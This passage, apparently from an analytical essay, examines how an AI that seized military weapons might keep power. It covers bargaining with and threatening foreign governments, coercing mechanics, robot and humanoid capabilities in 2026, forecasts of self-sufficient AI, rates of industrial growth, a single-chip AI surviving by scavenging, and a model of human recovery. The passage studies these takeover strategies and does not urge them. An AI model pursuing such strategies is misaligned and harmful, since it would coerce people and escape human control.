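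Shulman thinks an AI could do something similar by making deals with countries that are behind in AI. It would offer technology and ask for workers, server farms and robot factories that it controlled. The country would have trouble trusting it, but some of the benefits could be immediate and easy to check. The AI could also point out that if one government refused, another might accept. An AI that greatly strengthened its allies' forces would need fewer allies. Shulman cites the American invasions of Iraq, in which he recalls loss ratios of around 100 to 1, largely because American weapons were accurate.

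Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, though he could imagine an AI getting that help by posing as a human group. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments and could combine them with threats.

The comparison with the conquistadors is less encouraging for a captor than for the AI Shulman had in mind. Cortés kept his advantage in weapons from his landing in Mexico in 1519 until the Aztec capital fell in 1521, and his allies could see it at work. If a captor's aircraft stopped flying in the second week, potential allies would notice and might wait for the captor to lose.

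However, the AI could still offer knowledge, such as designs, stolen secrets or medical advances, after its last missile was gone, so its best bargain may depend little on the seized weapons. An ally would also solve the supply problem better than prisoners could, because its people would have their own reasons to keep their power stations running.

A deal with a foreign ally could take only days if the AI had prepared it before seizing the weapons. Otherwise, the ally would first have to decide whether the offer was real and then find a way to deliver anything. It probably could not make parts for another country's fighters. It could give the AI electricity and computers on its own territory, but it could also switch them off, so the AI would still depend on people. A human leader who fronted for the AI at home would give it much the same help and leave it similarly exposed.

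### Robots in late 2026

If robots could do the mechanics' work, the AI would not need to guard the mechanics or bargain with them. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, up 9% in a year. CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global* gives the federation's forecast that yearly installations will rise from just over 600,000 to 806,000 in 2029.

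Most of these machines do one job in one place. A welding arm on a car line cannot cross an airfield and change a fuel pump. Lee says such robots often do 90% of a task but need a person to bring them the box of parts, and the captor is short of people.

Humanoid robots could use tools and buildings designed for people, but few do real work yet. Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* cites a federation's estimate that about 7,000 were sold worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional use. Buyers used some to collect training data, and carmakers testing humanoids usually had fewer than ten each.

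Companies plan to use many more robots. GXO and Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Schaeffler, a German parts maker, expects to have 1,000 to 2,000 robots by 2032, starting this month with ones that move boxes (Reuters, *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants*, 2026). Tesla has begun making its Optimus humanoid in California and may ship it to customers next year (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). Vedomosti says Samsung wants all its factories to be fully or almost fully automated by 2030.

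The robots already working in factories are slow. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen humanoids at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. They load a part in 35 to 40 seconds, while a skilled worker takes about 15. They succeed more than 98% of the time, but reaching that rate took about 15,000 practice grasps and a lot of adjustment for oil stains and changing light. They logged around 1,000 hours in a year. Even if that figure is for each robot, it is about half of what a full-time employee works. The outlet does not expect humanoids to take over wiring, welding or painting in car factories for at least eight years.

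A captor's robots would often have to work in places they had never seen. In September the robot maker Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour managed 9%, so the recordings helped a lot. But if a repair had ten steps and a robot had a 56% chance of getting each one right, it would finish without a mistake about 0.3% of the time. At 98% per step, it would succeed about 82% of the time. A robot can often retry a failed step, but not if it has broken a part that it can't replace.

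In late 2026, a captor could perhaps use robots to move boxes of parts or keep watch over a site. The humanoids now at work could not replace an air base's ground crew, and the captor would have to seize them from many different owners.

### How long until AI needs nobody

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would include the AI systems, the chips, the power supply and robots able to maintain and replace everything. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

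Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoids are not very useful yet, but much of the gap between their forecasts comes from disagreeing about why. Cotra thinks the main problem is the robots' brains, in which case better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has far better touch and control than a robot's, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week has to go back to the factory.

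Lee and Cotra also disagree about know-how. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the chip factories if everyone who worked in them disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. Cotra expects that companies will have trained AI on much of that know-how before then, because it is profitable, and that future AI will be good at working out the rest by trial and error.

Recent numbers give some support to Cotra. Lee said that a rapid takeoff in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. City News Service expects Chinese humanoid shipments to reach 62,500 this year, up from about 18,000 in 2025. Lee also said he would watch cost and repairability, but there is less evidence on those.

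Cotra points out that a captor does not need to be self-sufficient to stay in power. She finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while people still did important physical work for them. No strike or refusal to work could hurt a captor that met her definition of self-sufficiency, so it would no longer need prisoners or allies.

### A small industry that copies itself

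One shortcut would be Shulman's compact kit for rebuilding industry, which he called a seed. He imagined something like a very advanced 3D printer, kept somewhere remote. It could still work if it were worse than today's specialised factories, as long as it made more parts than it lost to wear. With current technology, he said, it would have to be very large.

It is easier to estimate how quickly an automated industry could grow than when one will exist. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder finds that output could double about once a year if machines did all the work and everything the economy produced went into making more machines. With construction delays, doubling would take longer, but still less than two years.

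Growth from today's starting point would be slower, because there are few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder estimates that the economy's overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. A commenter on *the industrial explosion*, an online essay on the same subject, thinks such estimates may be too fast for factories that run on solar power, because making solar panels takes energy.

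All of Binder's figures assume AI that can do any cognitive work a person can, and a society that wants the growth, where investors pour in money and more people may go to work in factories while the boom lasts. A captor would be trying to expand its industry while people tried to stop it. If it held a thousandth of its opponents' industry and doubled every year while they stood still, it would need about ten years to catch up. It might be able to defend itself with much less industry than they had, but three weeks of growth at this rate would add only about 4%.

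In an online debate about AI takeover, one participant argued that an AI could start much smaller. Suppose everyone died at once and left behind a brilliant AI on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots could collect chips and panels from nearby houses, and each pair would run another copy of the AI. Solar panels last 30 years, and GPUs reportedly last decades if treated gently, which is much longer than AI Impacts allows. If one robot broke, another would repair it. Making new chips would take a long time, but the AI would have plenty of time and could use simpler methods that are too slow for human industry.

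The other participant thought that most of this equipment would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry. This sceptic expected power grids to collapse within days and the AI to have no electricity after two weeks at most, but cited a pair of Reddit threads for those times, so they are very rough. The sceptic had also said that AIs might need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, unless they had automated the economy first.

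The argument ended in partial agreement. The sceptic had missed that the solar panels were separate from the grid, and accepted that an AI with its own power could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully. By then the two sides were estimating different things. An AI that depends on the grid might lose power in days or weeks, while one with solar panels could keep a few computers running for years. Replacing a whole industry would take years at least, and probably much longer for an AI that started with two robots.

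A captor would also have living opponents. The scavenging robots would find people in those houses, and many of them would want to keep their solar panels during a blackout. The single-chip AI is therefore a better example of how a defeated captor might survive in hiding than of how it could hold a country.

### Arriving before people recover

How strong the weapons' replacement must be, and by when, depends on how fast people recover. Suppose the seized weapons start with a strength of 100 and decline with a time constant of 5 days. The attack reduces people's strength to zero, and each day they restore a fixed share of what is still missing as they recover toward 100. These numbers are invented, but a recovery rate of 2% a day matches the earlier figure of 35 days for half of the damaged targets to return.

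| Share of the missing strength restored each day | Day people overtake the weapons | People's strength on day 35 | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 97 | 100 |
| 2% | 9 | 51 | 100 |
| 0.2% | 17 | 7 | 52 |

From the day people become stronger than the seized weapons, the captor's new source of strength has to make up the difference. At 2% a day, a source that arrived on day 35 would be almost four weeks late. The captor would then need about half of its original strength just to match people.

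Longer-lasting damage gives the captor a little more time before it needs a new force, and greatly reduces how strong that force must be. Slowing recovery to a tenth of the speed gains the captor only eight days, but cuts the strength it needs on day 35 from 51 to 7. A few hundred loyal troops from an ally might then be enough, where the captor would otherwise have needed an army. But the damage could also wreck the power stations and roads that the new force depended on.

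The captor could use one source of strength to hold out until another is ready. If coerced mechanics made the weapons decline ten times more slowly, people recovering at 2% a day would overtake the weapons after about five weeks instead of nine days. That might be long enough to make a deal with an ally, but it would not be long enough to build a robot industry. The captor would need to have most of that industry in place before the seizure, or spend years afterwards building it under someone else's protection.
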